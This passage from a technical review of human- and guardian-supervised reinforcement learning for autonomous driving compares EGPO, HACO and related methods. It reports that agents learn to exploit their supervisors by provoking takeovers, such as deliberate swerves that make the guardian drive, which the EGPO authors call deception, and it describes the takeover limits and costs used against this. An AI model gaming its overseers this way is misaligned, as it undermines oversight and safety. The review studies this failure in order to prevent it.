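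In a small example from Spencer and colleagues, an agent can turn left or right, and turning left always leads to a bad state, where the human takes over and demonstrates the way out. None of HG-DAgger's data covers the first decision, so the agent can learn the way out perfectly, with zero loss, and still turn left every time. A driving agent with this flaw would become very good at recovering from the edge of the road without learning to stay away from it. EIL, unlike HG-DAgger, marks the left turn as bad.

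The EIL experiments used a one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp right turn in a corridor. At each step, the car chose among 64 short precomputed manoeuvres, each scored by a weighted sum of a few features such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. The last 15 agent steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, counted as bad.

| Method | Human steps before collision-free driving | Total steps | Jerkiness of steering at the end |
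|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL's 311 steps amount to about one minute of human control. At the same step rate, the whole session would have lasted three to four minutes, including the time the human spent watching. HG-DAgger needed fewer human steps, but its final policy weaved jerkily down the corridor, probably because most of its data came from emergency recoveries. In simulation, however, EIL needed fewer human steps than HG-DAgger. Needing so little human control is impressive, but the task was a single corner with no traffic, and it relied on a premade map and hand-chosen features.

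In simulation, where a program played the human, the researchers also varied how readily the program took over. An expert that stepped in too early kept the agent from reaching the states it needed to learn about, and one that waited too long gave it almost nothing to learn from. The expert's consistency also mattered. In a racing game where the expert often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

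### Human guidance with a reward

An agent that only imitates a person is unlikely to drive better than that person. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hug-DRL (deep reinforcement learning with real-time human guidance), which therefore keeps the reward and adds the human's actions to an actor-critic learner. The learner is TD3, an off-policy algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation.

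During a takeover the critics learn the value of the action that the car executed, which is the human's:

$$L_Q=\big(r+\gamma\min_{j=1,2}Q'_j(s',\mu'(s'))-Q(s,a_h)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the actor, and primes on $Q$ and $\mu$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks. Some earlier methods stopped there. The actor then continues to improve its own action according to the critic, while the critic is learning about a different action, and Wu and colleagues argue that the two networks can pull in inconsistent directions. So they add an imitation term to the actor's loss, which applies only to human steps:

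$$L_\mu=-Q_1(s,\mu(s))+I(s)\,\omega\,\|a_h-\mu(s)\|^2.$$

Other researchers had used such a term with a fixed weight $\omega$. In Hug-DRL the weight depends on how much better the critic rates the human's action than the agent's:

$$\omega=\eta^k\big(\max\big[e^{\,Q_1(s,a_h)-Q_1(s,\mu(s))},\,1\big]-1\big).$$

If the human's action is worth one point more than the agent's, the bracket is $e-1\approx1.72$. If it is worth less, the weight is zero and the actor ignores it. The factor $\eta$ is slightly below 1 and $k$ counts episodes, so the human's influence fades as training goes on. This weighting is meant to protect the agent from bad advice, but it relies on the critic's estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when advice is most useful. It could give a good correction zero weight because the critic has not yet learned what the action leads to.

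### Forty people at the wheel

Most of the earlier studies had only one to three human supervisors, too few to show much about how people differ. Wu and colleagues recruited 40 supervisors for a simulator with a steering wheel and three monitors. The agent had to overtake cars on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing, and a collision ended the episode. A takeover began when the supervisor turned the wheel by more than five degrees and ended when they held it still for 0.2 seconds.

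In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers practised for 30 minutes and then each helped train three agents without knowing which was which. One used Hug-DRL, another used a fixed imitation weight, and in the third only the critics learned from the human. A fourth agent, plain TD3, trained without help. Training lasted 500 episodes, but the participants supervised only 30 in every 100, and the monitors were off for the rest. The same ten people later supervised Hug-DRL continuously. They had practised for another 30 minutes by then, so any improvement might be partly due to experience rather than the extra supervision.

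Ten newcomers, five of them without a driving licence, supervised Hug-DRL without a practice session. Another 15 people helped fine-tune agents that could already drive, with takeovers allowed in the first ten of 30 episodes. The finished agents were then tested in five new scenarios, including an empty road and streets with motorcycles and buses. The same scenarios were used to test agents trained by behaviour cloning and by a version of DAgger that, like HG-DAgger, recorded only the human's corrections.

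Wu and colleagues concluded that Hug-DRL made training more efficient and improved the agent's performance without requiring particular expertise or experience from the participants. The adaptive weight is a plausible reason, since it filters out actions that the critic scores poorly. But the comparison by licence had only five people in each group, so it would have revealed a very large effect of driving experience but could easily have missed a moderate one. The task was also simple enough that someone without a licence could probably see when the car was about to hit something.

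The same group also changed how often the agent revisits human steps. A few minutes of takeovers can get lost in a replay buffer full of the agent's own driving. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu and colleagues give each human step the priority

$$p_i=|\delta_i|+\varepsilon+e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\pi(s))},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error in the critic's prediction and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The agent's own steps get only the first two terms. The chance of drawing a step from the buffer is proportional to $p_i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ and an error of 0.5 for both, a human step that the critic rates one point above the agent's choice comes up about six times as often as an agent step. They report more than a sevenfold gain in efficiency on their task. The method also subtracts a penalty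 from the reward at the moment a takeover begins, and the group trained a model of human behaviour to stand in for tired participants, much as the Blocker does in HIRL.

### The agent's data and the human's time

Of these methods, only HG-DAgger discards the agent's own driving. The others learn from it, but each needs an extra assumption or input. IWR must treat the agent's actions as correct, including those that led to a takeover. EIL needs someone to choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad, and it depends on the supervisor being consistent. HIRL and Hug-DRL can learn from every step, but only with a reward designed for the task.

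None of these earlier methods directly limits the human's work. In the HG-DAgger and IWR experiments, the operator had to fill a quota of human driving in each round. HG-DAgger fell short of its quota only in the last round, when the agent needed too little help for the operator to fill it. EIL comes closer to limiting the work because it trains the agent to stay in situations where the human has no reason to step in. Penalizing the agent at the start of a takeover has a similar effect. These measures reduce takeovers, but a human still has to watch the agent. Even the intermittent schedule in the Hug-DRL study required 150 supervised episodes per agent.

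*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two later methods from robotics, RLIF and HIL-SERL. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it does not need near-perfect corrections. HIL-SERL stores corrections both with the demonstrations and with the agent's own experience. Operators of such systems generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and carry out the correction.

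## EGPO: a trained policy as guardian

Expert-guided policy optimisation (EGPO) uses a trained driving policy instead of a human to supervise the agent. Peng and colleagues call this supervisor the guardian. It consists of an expert driving policy and a switch function that determines at every step whether the agent or the expert controls the car. Because both parts are explicit functions, researchers can try to prove a limit on failures during training.

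### When the guardian takes over

In each state $s$, the expert policy $\mathcal{E}$ assigns a probability $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$ to every action the agent might propose. The switch accepts the actions whose probability reaches a threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\eta(s)=\{a:\mathcal{E}(a|s)\ge\eta\}.$$

If the agent's action is in this set, the car executes it. Otherwise the guardian draws an action from its own policy, and the switch sets a marker $\hat c$ to 1 to record the takeover. The car therefore follows a mixture of the two policies, $\hat\pi$. For an action that the switch accepts,

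$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\pi(a|s)+F(s)\,\mathcal{E}(a|s),$$

where $F(s)$ is the probability that the agent proposes something the switch rejects. For any other action the first term drops out, because only the guardian can then have chosen it.

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$ is a probability density, which can exceed 1. Considering steering alone, on a scale from −1 to 1, suppose the guardian would steer 0.1 on average and the agent proposes 0.3. If the guardian's choices follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the density at 0.3 is 1.2, which is above a threshold of 0.05, so the action is allowed. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the density is 0.003 and the guardian takes over. The action is equally safe in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the switch measures how unusual the action would be for this particular guardian, which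 is only a proxy for danger.

When $\eta=0$, the guardian never takes over and the algorithm reduces to SAC. In Peng and colleagues' tests, performance fell as $\eta$ rose above 0.05. They attributed the drop to the agent having less freedom to explore.

### How an agent can exploit its guardian

The reward depends on what the car does, regardless of who is driving. Suppose the agent's own acceptable driving would earn 150 points over the rest of a route and the guardian's would earn 300. If the agent proposes a swerve off the road at every step, the guardian drives the whole way, so in training, proposing constant swerves earns 300 points. The agent never experiences the crash that swerving would cause without a guardian, so it has no data from which to learn that swerving would earn less.

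Peng and colleagues describe this as the agent deceiving the guardian, but ordinary reward maximisation is enough to produce it. The HIRL agent in Road Runner benefited from its supervisor's mistakes, whereas this agent can gain reward from dangerous actions even when the guardian makes no mistakes, because the guardian drives well after taking over. When the researchers trained an agent without any limit on takeovers, the guardian intervened extremely often. When tested without the guardian, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road and never reached a destination. Li and colleagues later saw the same failure with a human supervisor.

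EGPO counters it with a limit $C$ on the expected amount of guardian driving per episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t\Big]\le C.$$

The experiments used $C=20$, or about two seconds of guardian driving if one ignores the discount. A second critic, $Q^C$, learns in the same way as the ordinary one, but with $\hat c$ in place of the reward, so it predicts how much guardian driving an action will lead to. The agent then maximises

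$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-\lambda\,Q^C(s,a)\big],$$

where the middle term is SAC's bonus for randomness and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. In the example above, suppose that constant swerving leads to 400 steps of guardian driving and the agent's own driving to 20. Without discounting and with $\lambda=0.5$, swerving is worth $300-200=100$ and honest driving $150-10=140$, so swerving no longer pays.

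To set $\lambda$, EGPO uses the control-engineering fix from Stooke and colleagues, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. With $\delta$ as the current excess over the limit,

$$\lambda= 5\,\delta+0.01\sum\delta+0.1\,\Delta\delta,$$

where the sum runs over all training iterations so far and $\Delta\delta$ is the change since the last one. If the excess has been 40 steps for ten iterations, $\lambda$ is $200+4+0=204$, and avoiding takeovers matters far more to the agent than the reward. If the excess then disappears, $\lambda$ becomes $0+4-4=0$ at the next iteration. A multiplier that only accumulates would stay at its peak until takeovers fell below the limit.

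### Learning from the guardian's driving

The replay buffer stores the guardian's steps along with the agent's own. This exposes the critic to the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues described, since the critic may overestimate the value of a swerve that the guardian always prevented.

To correct for it, Peng and colleagues borrow conservative Q-learning (CQL), which other researchers had developed for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. To the critic's usual squared Bellman error they add the term

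$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^{\mathcal E},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^{\mathcal E},\,a\sim\mathcal{E}}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

with $\beta=3$. Here $\mathcal{B}^{\mathcal E}$ contains only the partial demonstrations, the steps in which the guardian drove. Minimising the term lowers the value of whatever the agent would do in those states and raises the value of what the guardian does. If the critic rates a swerve at 15 and braking at 12, and the agent would certainly swerve, the term equals $3\times(15-12)=9$. Training pushes the first value down and the second up, and it continues to push after braking has overtaken swerving. The Bellman error keeps the gap from growing without limit, since it penalises values far from the rewards the car actually collected.

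The added term assumes that the guardian was right whenever it took over. If it took over only because a harmless action was unusual, the critic learns to undervalue that action.

### The bound on failures during training

Peng and colleagues assume that in every state the guardian's own probability of choosing an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$. Let $\hat V$ be the expected discounted number of failures in an episode with the guardian present. Their theorem states that

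$$\hat V\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_\eta\right),$$

where $K'_\eta$ is the largest area that the set of accepted actions covers in any state.

The 1 in the bracket accounts for the guardian's own failures, which come to at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if it drives alone. The $1/\eta$ accounts for unsafe actions that the switch lets through. Every accepted action has a density of at least $\eta$ under the guardian's policy, and the guardian's probability of an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$, so the accepted unsafe actions can cover an area of at most $\epsilon/\eta$. The last term accounts for actions that are harmless at the time but lead to states in which the guardian may later fail.

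With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.1$, $K'_\eta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.01}\,(1+10+99)=0.1\times110=11.$$

A car that failed at every step would score 100, so a bound of 11 guarantees little. With $\epsilon=0.00001$ the bound falls to 0.11, but this requires the guardian to make at most one unsafe choice in 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours of driving.

The guardian in the experiments was far less safe than that. It averaged 1.26 cost events per test drive, and a drive took roughly 500 steps, judging by the returns and speeds. At about 0.0025 cost events per step, the bound would be about 28 with the other values unchanged. It would be higher still because $\epsilon$ must hold in the worst state and not just on average. Measured costs during EGPO's training were nevertheless close to zero, so the evidence for its safety comes from the experiment, not the theorem.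 The theorem also favours a high $\eta$, while the agent learned best with a low one.

The proof also has a gap. One step requires that the agent's density $\pi(a|s)$ never exceed 1, which is true of probabilities for discrete actions but not of densities for continuous steering. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\eta=0.1$, the guardian could accept a region of unsafe actions with an area of 0.01. An agent that spread its choices widely would rarely choose an action in that region, but one that had learned to do so in every state would fail at every step, for a total of 100, without triggering a takeover. An agent would be unlikely to learn this by accident, but the bound does not rule it out.

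The assumption about the guardian is also demanding, because it covers states the guardian would never have got into by itself. If the agent has already entered a bend much too fast, there may be no safe action left. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a test of this in CARLA in which a rule-based expert took over shortly before collisions. The expert's plan did not always prevent the crash, partly because the takeover came too late and partly because the expert had too few manoeuvres to choose from.

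The bound applies to the mixture $\hat\pi$, not to the agent driving alone. It holds equally when the mixture includes the agent trained without a limit on takeovers, which left the road on every test drive.

### Results in MetaDrive

The guardian was a policy trained by PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier. For its training, Peng and colleagues doubled the cost of collisions and added penalties for dangerous actions. They then trained EGPO and the competing methods five times each and tested the agents on the held-out scenes without the guardian. The imitation methods and CQL learned from the same guardian that supervised EGPO.

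| Driver | Success rate | Test cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| CQL on recorded guardian driving | 72% | 0.24 |
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 68% | 8.68 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 43% | 1.03 |

EGPO's lead over SAC is partly due to the short training runs. They lasted about 200,000 steps, and in Li and colleagues' later experiments SAC with a fixed penalty reached 82% after a million. EGPO's step count also leaves out the guardian's own training, in which a single batch held 160,000 steps, almost as many as a whole EGPO run. The comparison with CQL and DAgger is fairer because those methods benefited from the same guardian, and EGPO still beat CQL by 13 percentage points and DAgger by 19.

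EGPO's agent had less than half its guardian's test cost, but every other method that learned from this guardian, including plain behavior cloning, also had a lower cost than the guardian. The guardian chose its actions partly at random, and the agents may have had lower costs because they learned its typical action without the random variation.

Peng and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time:

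| Version of EGPO | Success rate | Test cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85% | 0.56 |
| Without the CQL term | 80% | 0.43 |
| Without any environmental reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| Without the PID controller | 67% | 0.59 |
| With distance rules as the switch | 57% | 0.91 |
| Without a limit on takeovers | 0% | 1.00 |

The limit on takeovers is essential, and the PID controller makes a large difference. The evidence for the CQL term is weak, since a gap of five points is no larger than the usual variation between runs. More surprisingly, the agent's performance fell little without a reward. It still did better than DAgger when it learned only from the guardian's interventions and demonstrations, and the later method HACO uses no reward.

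Guardian quality also mattered. Repeating the training with two earlier versions of the guardian, which succeeded on 60% and 30% of test drives, led to more safety violations during training and lower returns for the finished agents. The researchers suspect that a poor guardian takes over too erratically for the agent to learn much from the takeovers.

### If the guardian can already drive

The guardian reached its destination on 86% of test drives and the agent it trained on 85%, so anyone who already has such a guardian could use it to drive the car instead of training an agent. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) found something similar outside driving. It compared five methods of learning with an expert controller, not including EGPO, on four simulated control tasks. On the two tasks where the expert was already about as good as reinforcement learning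 could get, no method beat plain SAC by more than about 1%. On an aircraft task with a weak expert, SAC alone ended with a strongly negative return, while four of the five methods scored above 9,000 out of a possible 10,000.

A guardian would therefore be most useful if it could be mediocre, and that is where EGPO struggles. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent that wants to overtake a slow car while a cautious guardian would stay behind it. Overtaking is improbable under the guardian's policy, so the guardian takes over each time and the agent never learns to overtake. Their alternative, TS2C (teacher-student shared control), compares values instead of probabilities. The guardian steps in if

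$$V^{\mathcal E}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\mathcal E}(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon,$$

that is, if the agent's choice would cost more than $\varepsilon$ in expected return, assuming the guardian drove from then on. (This $\varepsilon$ is a threshold, not the guardian's error rate.) It also steps in when its value estimates disagree too much to be trusted. The corresponding safety bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ where EGPO's grows with the square of that, a factor of 100 against 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$.

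In MetaDrive, TS2C agents learned to drive well within 200,000 steps with a strong, medium or weak guardian, whereas the medium and weak guardians limited EGPO's performance. EGPO also did very badly with a guardian trained by SAC, whose choices were less random than those of the PPO guardian. As in the steering example, a guardian with a narrow range of likely actions rejects almost everything the agent does. Three of the researchers who developed EGPO worked on this comparison, so they had little reason to make it look bad, although they were promoting a new method. TS2C needs a reward to estimate its values, but EGPO's switch does not.

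A guardian could also be trained on an easier task. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that had learned basic driving in a simpler setting supervised agents that had to change lanes on a simulated highway. EGPO agents crashed in 1%, 3% and 4% of test drives in light, medium and dense traffic, against 5%, 5% and 6% for PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier. When cars replayed traffic recorded on a real highway, EGPO agents crashed in 11% of drives and the PPO agents in 15%. Huang and colleagues' own method did at least as well as EGPO in every setting. The researchers note that EGPO's safety cost hardly improved during training, and suggest that replacing actions may not be enough to adapt an agent to a new task.

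Peng and colleagues answer the objection differently. Their guardian stands in for a human instructor, and they planned to replace it with a real one. Even a stand-in can need a lot of training. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) used an expert trained for 20 million steps to drive a straight MetaDrive road with cones and one roadblock.

The EGPO paper also reports a trial with one person supervising on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the agent succeeded on 90% of test drives, with a total training cost of about 6. SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, at a training cost of 452. A policy cloned from 15,000 steps of the person's driving never reached its destination. The result is promising, but with only one map, the agent may have mostly learned that road rather than general driving skills. The paper also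 describes a plan to extend the method to a mobile robot, with a person watching through its camera and steering remotely, but gives no results.

Using a person as the guardian also changes the method. The trained guardian checks every proposed action before the car executes it, while a person has to see the car start to go wrong and then react. A person cannot state the probability that they would have chosen the agent's action. The switch function and its threshold $\eta$ therefore no longer apply, and neither does the bound on training failures.

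## HACO: learning from takeovers without a reward

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li and colleagues presented in 2022, replaces EGPO's guardian with a person, who alone decides when to take over. The algorithm learns from when the person took over and what they did next. It uses no reward, which had made only a small difference to EGPO.

### At the steering wheel

The supervisor keeps both hands on a steering wheel while watching the agent drive. Pressing a paddle beside the wheel starts a takeover, and the supervisor then drives with the wheel and pedals. The agent keeps proposing actions during the takeover, but the car doesn't execute them. Each step of a takeover therefore gives the algorithm two actions for the same state, the supervisor's $a_h$ and the agent's overridden $a_n$. Both go into the replay buffer, along with data from the agent's driving between takeovers.

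The public code, decisionforce's *HACO* (2022), hides the simulator's reward from the agent. According to the repository, the main experiment needs about an hour of human help over 50 maps, while an easier version uses one map and takes ten minutes on a keyboard.

### A value learned from takeovers

HACO's critic learns a proxy value $Q(s,a)$, which should be high for actions the person would approve of. Training minimises

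$$\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2+I\,\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big),$$

where $\hat a$ is the action the car executed and $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term comes from conservative Q-learning, which EGPO also used. It pushes the value of the person's action up and the value of the overridden action down. The first term is the usual Bellman error, except that its target contains no reward:

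$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q'(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big].$$

Here $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and $-\alpha\log\pi$ is SAC's bonus for randomness.

Although the Bellman equation here has no reward term, takeovers still supply value that it can pass back to earlier steps. During a takeover, $\hat a$ is the person's action and the loss is lowest at $Q(s,a_h)=y+\tfrac12$, so each recorded step of human driving in effect carries a reward of 0.5. Suppose the person brakes for one step and hands back control in a state worth 0. Ignoring the randomness bonus, braking is worth 0.5. Once the agent has learned to brake there too, the action just before braking is worth $0.99\times0.5=0.495$, and the action ten steps before braking is worth about 0.45. The agent can thus learn to approach a situation that it knows how to handle, which a method that copies the person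 step by step does not teach.

Li and colleagues checked what the critic had learned by placing the car at different points on a map and plotting the proxy value. It was low near traffic cones and beside a merging car. In one scene the agent could pass a slow vehicle on either side, and the values were much higher on the right. They say this resembles the human preference for passing on that side, so the critic seems to have learned a driver's preference as well as which positions are dangerous.

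The randomness bonus keeps the agent trying different actions, so it finds the states that takeovers have made valuable. It also makes the agent harder to supervise. In later experiments by Peng and colleagues, who developed PVP, people reported that randomised agents swung about and that sudden swerves towards the roadside were hard to catch. But removing the randomness from HACO lowered its success rate in their CARLA test from 40% to 20%.

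They also criticise HACO for drawing its training batches uniformly from a single buffer. By the end of a 30,000-step session in which a human drove 8,316 steps, a batch of 1,024 contains about 284 human steps on average. Rare manoeuvres, such as pulling away from a standstill, are a tiny part of those, and an agent could forget them even after the person had demonstrated them several times.

### The cost of a takeover

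If human driving is the only source of value, driving well without help earns the agent nothing extra, and steering into trouble can pay. EGPO had the same problem with its guardian. HACO's answer is a cost for actions that trigger a takeover, based on the angle between the two actions:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the cost runs from 0 to 2. Each action is a pair (steering, acceleration), with negative numbers for left and for braking. If the agent chooses (−0.5, 0.5) and the person chooses (0.5, 0.5), the steering and acceleration products cancel, so the similarity is 0 and the cost is 1. If both keep the same steering but reduce acceleration to 0.1, the cost rises to 1.92 because steering now makes up most of both actions.

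The cost uses cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, so it is 0 if the agent brakes at (0, −0.1) and the person at (0, −1). The agent used a tenth of the force, and in an emergency that could be its only mistake. The cost can also be high when the actions barely differ. If one steers 0.01 to the left and the other 0.01 to the right, the cost is 2, the maximum, although the car would move almost the same way. The proxy value can correct some of this, since it is still higher for the person's hard braking than for the agent's gentle braking.

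Li and colleagues chose the cosine cost over a flat cost of 1 because people react late. Suppose the agent swerves but is already steering back when the person takes over seven steps later. A flat cost would punish the correction, while the cosine cost is close to zero if the person steers the same way.

HACO applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover, on the grounds that the agent's action at that step triggered the takeover and so must have gone against the person's intention. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about late reactions, which implies that the action at that step may be a good one. The case for exempting the later steps is stronger, because the car never executes the agent's proposed actions during a takeover, so their consequences are unknown. Since only the first step counts, a one-second takeover can incur the same cost as a ten-second one. EGPO's limit,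 by contrast, counted every step the guardian drove.

A second critic learns the intervention value, the discounted sum of the costs to come:

$$Q^{int}(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{int}(s',a')\big].$$

This passes some of a takeover's cost back to earlier actions. A swerve seven steps before the takeover receives about 93% of that cost. But if the agent has corrected itself by the time the human takes over and the cost is zero, the swerve is not penalized.

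The actor then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-Q^{int}(s,a)\big].$$

For example, drifting towards the road edge might have a proxy value of 3, because a rescue usually follows, and an intervention value of 1.5, while staying in lane has values of 2 and 0.2. The agent would drift if it considered only the proxy value. Subtracting the intervention value gives 1.5 for drifting and 1.8 for staying in lane, so the agent stays in lane. EGPO adjusted the weight of its takeover penalty during training, while HACO's published objective gives both values a fixed weight of one. The proxy value has no natural unit, so equal weights may not suit another task.

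### Whether the takeover identifies the mistake

HACO assumes that the agent's action at the takeover was worse than the person's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and scored each action with a value function from a separately trained policy. The agent's actions were about as good when people took over as when they did not. Takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People's corrections were often poor, and the fully trained agent preferred actions with higher values than theirs in the same states.

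A looming collision is a clearer prompt than a stuck robot arm, so takeovers in traffic may identify the mistake more reliably. But driving supervisors also have to handle agents that drive too slowly or stop, and blaming a single action for that makes little sense. *Q-OIL* offers another way to stop agents from seeking takeovers. It gives human steps a bonus but calculates the value of future steps with a separate critic trained without the bonus, so the bonus cannot spread to the actions that led to the takeover. That critic learns from a task reward, which HACO does not have.

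In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise cars in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. The supervisors sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover. Treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, probably because many of them were harmless. Zhu and colleagues instead asked the supervisors to rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, and used the ratings to train a cost function to identify which actions were at fault. On a four-lane highway, their agent crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger.

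To isolate the effect of delay, they also trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid, using either prompt corrections or an equal amount of late ones, all from a program acting as the expert. The average reward was 4,165 with prompt corrections and 3,343 with late ones. None of these tests included HACO, but they suggest that penalizing the agent only at the takeover step misses useful information. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last.

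### The bound on failures during training

Like the EGPO paper, the HACO paper includes a theorem about failures during training. It assumes that in any state the person chooses an unsafe action with probability at most $\epsilon$ and lets an unsafe action of the agent pass with probability at most $\kappa$. With $K'$ as the largest area of actions that the person would accept in any state, the expected discounted number of failures is supposed to be at most

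$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right).$$

The proof does not justify squaring $\epsilon$. Its second-to-last line has a single $\epsilon$ in that position, and the last line adds a second factor without explanation. EGPO's bound, derived by a similar argument, has no square there. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K'=1$ and both error rates at 0.001, the published formula gives 0.21 failures out of a possible 100, while the corrected one gives 10.1. The proof also repeats EGPO's mistake with probability densities, so here too the evidence for safe training has to come from the experiments.

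### Results in MetaDrive

Li and colleagues trained HACO three times, with one person supervising each experiment. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for an average of 8,316 steps. The reinforcement-learning methods were each trained five times without a supervisor, for a million steps per run. They included constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost within its limit at every update.

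HG-DAgger and IWR were each run only once. Both started with behavior cloning on 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, because 10,000 or 20,000 steps had not been enough to teach basic skills. They then went through four rounds of 5,000 steps with a person supervising.

| Method | Steps used | Training violations | Test violations per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
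| SAC with a fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 69% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 1.18 | 51% |
| CPO | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 1.71 | 21% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |

HACO produced an agent about as good as the best SAC agent with roughly a ninetieth of the training violations, a gap far too large to be explained by variation between runs. After training, HACO was no safer than SAC. It had 0.79 violations per drive against SAC's 0.73, a negligible difference given the standard deviation of 1.18 across SAC's runs. Their success rates, 83% and 82%, were also indistinguishable, although HACO's runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 4 points against 18.

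The two other takeover methods, IWR and HG-DAgger, help separate the supervisor's effect from the algorithm's. Both had fewer than 80 training violations, so most of the safety in training comes from having a human supervisor. HACO's own contribution is to learn more from the takeovers. It beat IWR by 19 percentage points and HG-DAgger by 79, without starting from any recorded driving. Each method was run only once, so the exact margins are uncertain, but the gap to HG-DAgger is unlikely to be due to chance.

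Methods whose only human input was recorded driving also did badly. Conservative Q-learning on 36,000 recorded steps reached 11%. GAIL, which trains an agent until a second network can no longer distinguish its driving from the person's, reached 13% and had about 3,700 training violations because its agent practised without a supervisor.

Neither the training nor the finished agent was safe by ordinary standards. Training produced 30 violations in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person watching the whole time. The trained agent had about five times as many violations as human drivers, who averaged 0.16 per drive in the recorded drives and reached the destination in 98% of them.

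*HAIM-DRL* (2024), which introduced an extension of HACO, reports a rerun of HACO with a driver who had seven years' experience. HACO again had 30 training violations and an 83% success rate, with 8,369 human steps. This is encouraging but may not be a fully independent check, because the row for CPO matches the original to the last digit, and so at least part of the table seems to be reused. The result also depends on the set-up, since HACO succeeded on only 14% of test drives when Peng and colleagues ran it with a keyboard.

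The person's workload is harder to judge. Li and colleagues report that takeovers became less frequent as training went on. In the *HAIM-DRL* rerun, however, the person was still driving about 30% of the time after 20,000 steps, close to the average for the whole session. A million steps of SAC or PPO took about 42 hours on that team's computers, but required no human supervision.

### Removing parts of the method

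Li and colleagues also changed HACO in three ways:

| Version | Test return | Test violations per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 40% |
| Flat takeover cost | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| No takeover cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |

Without a takeover cost, the agent drove straight towards the road boundary, as EGPO's agent did without a limit on its guardian. During training, a supervisor might mistake such an agent for a slow learner, because each rescue would look like a normal correction.

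The agent trained with the flat cost never left its starting point. The researchers blame badly timed takeovers, which led to penalties for correct actions. An agent that has learned almost nothing will trigger a takeover soon after it sets off, whatever it does. If every takeover carries the same cost, the agent gets no credit for nearly correct actions and may learn to avoid the cost by standing still. With the cosine cost, it can drive without being penalised if its actions match the person's.

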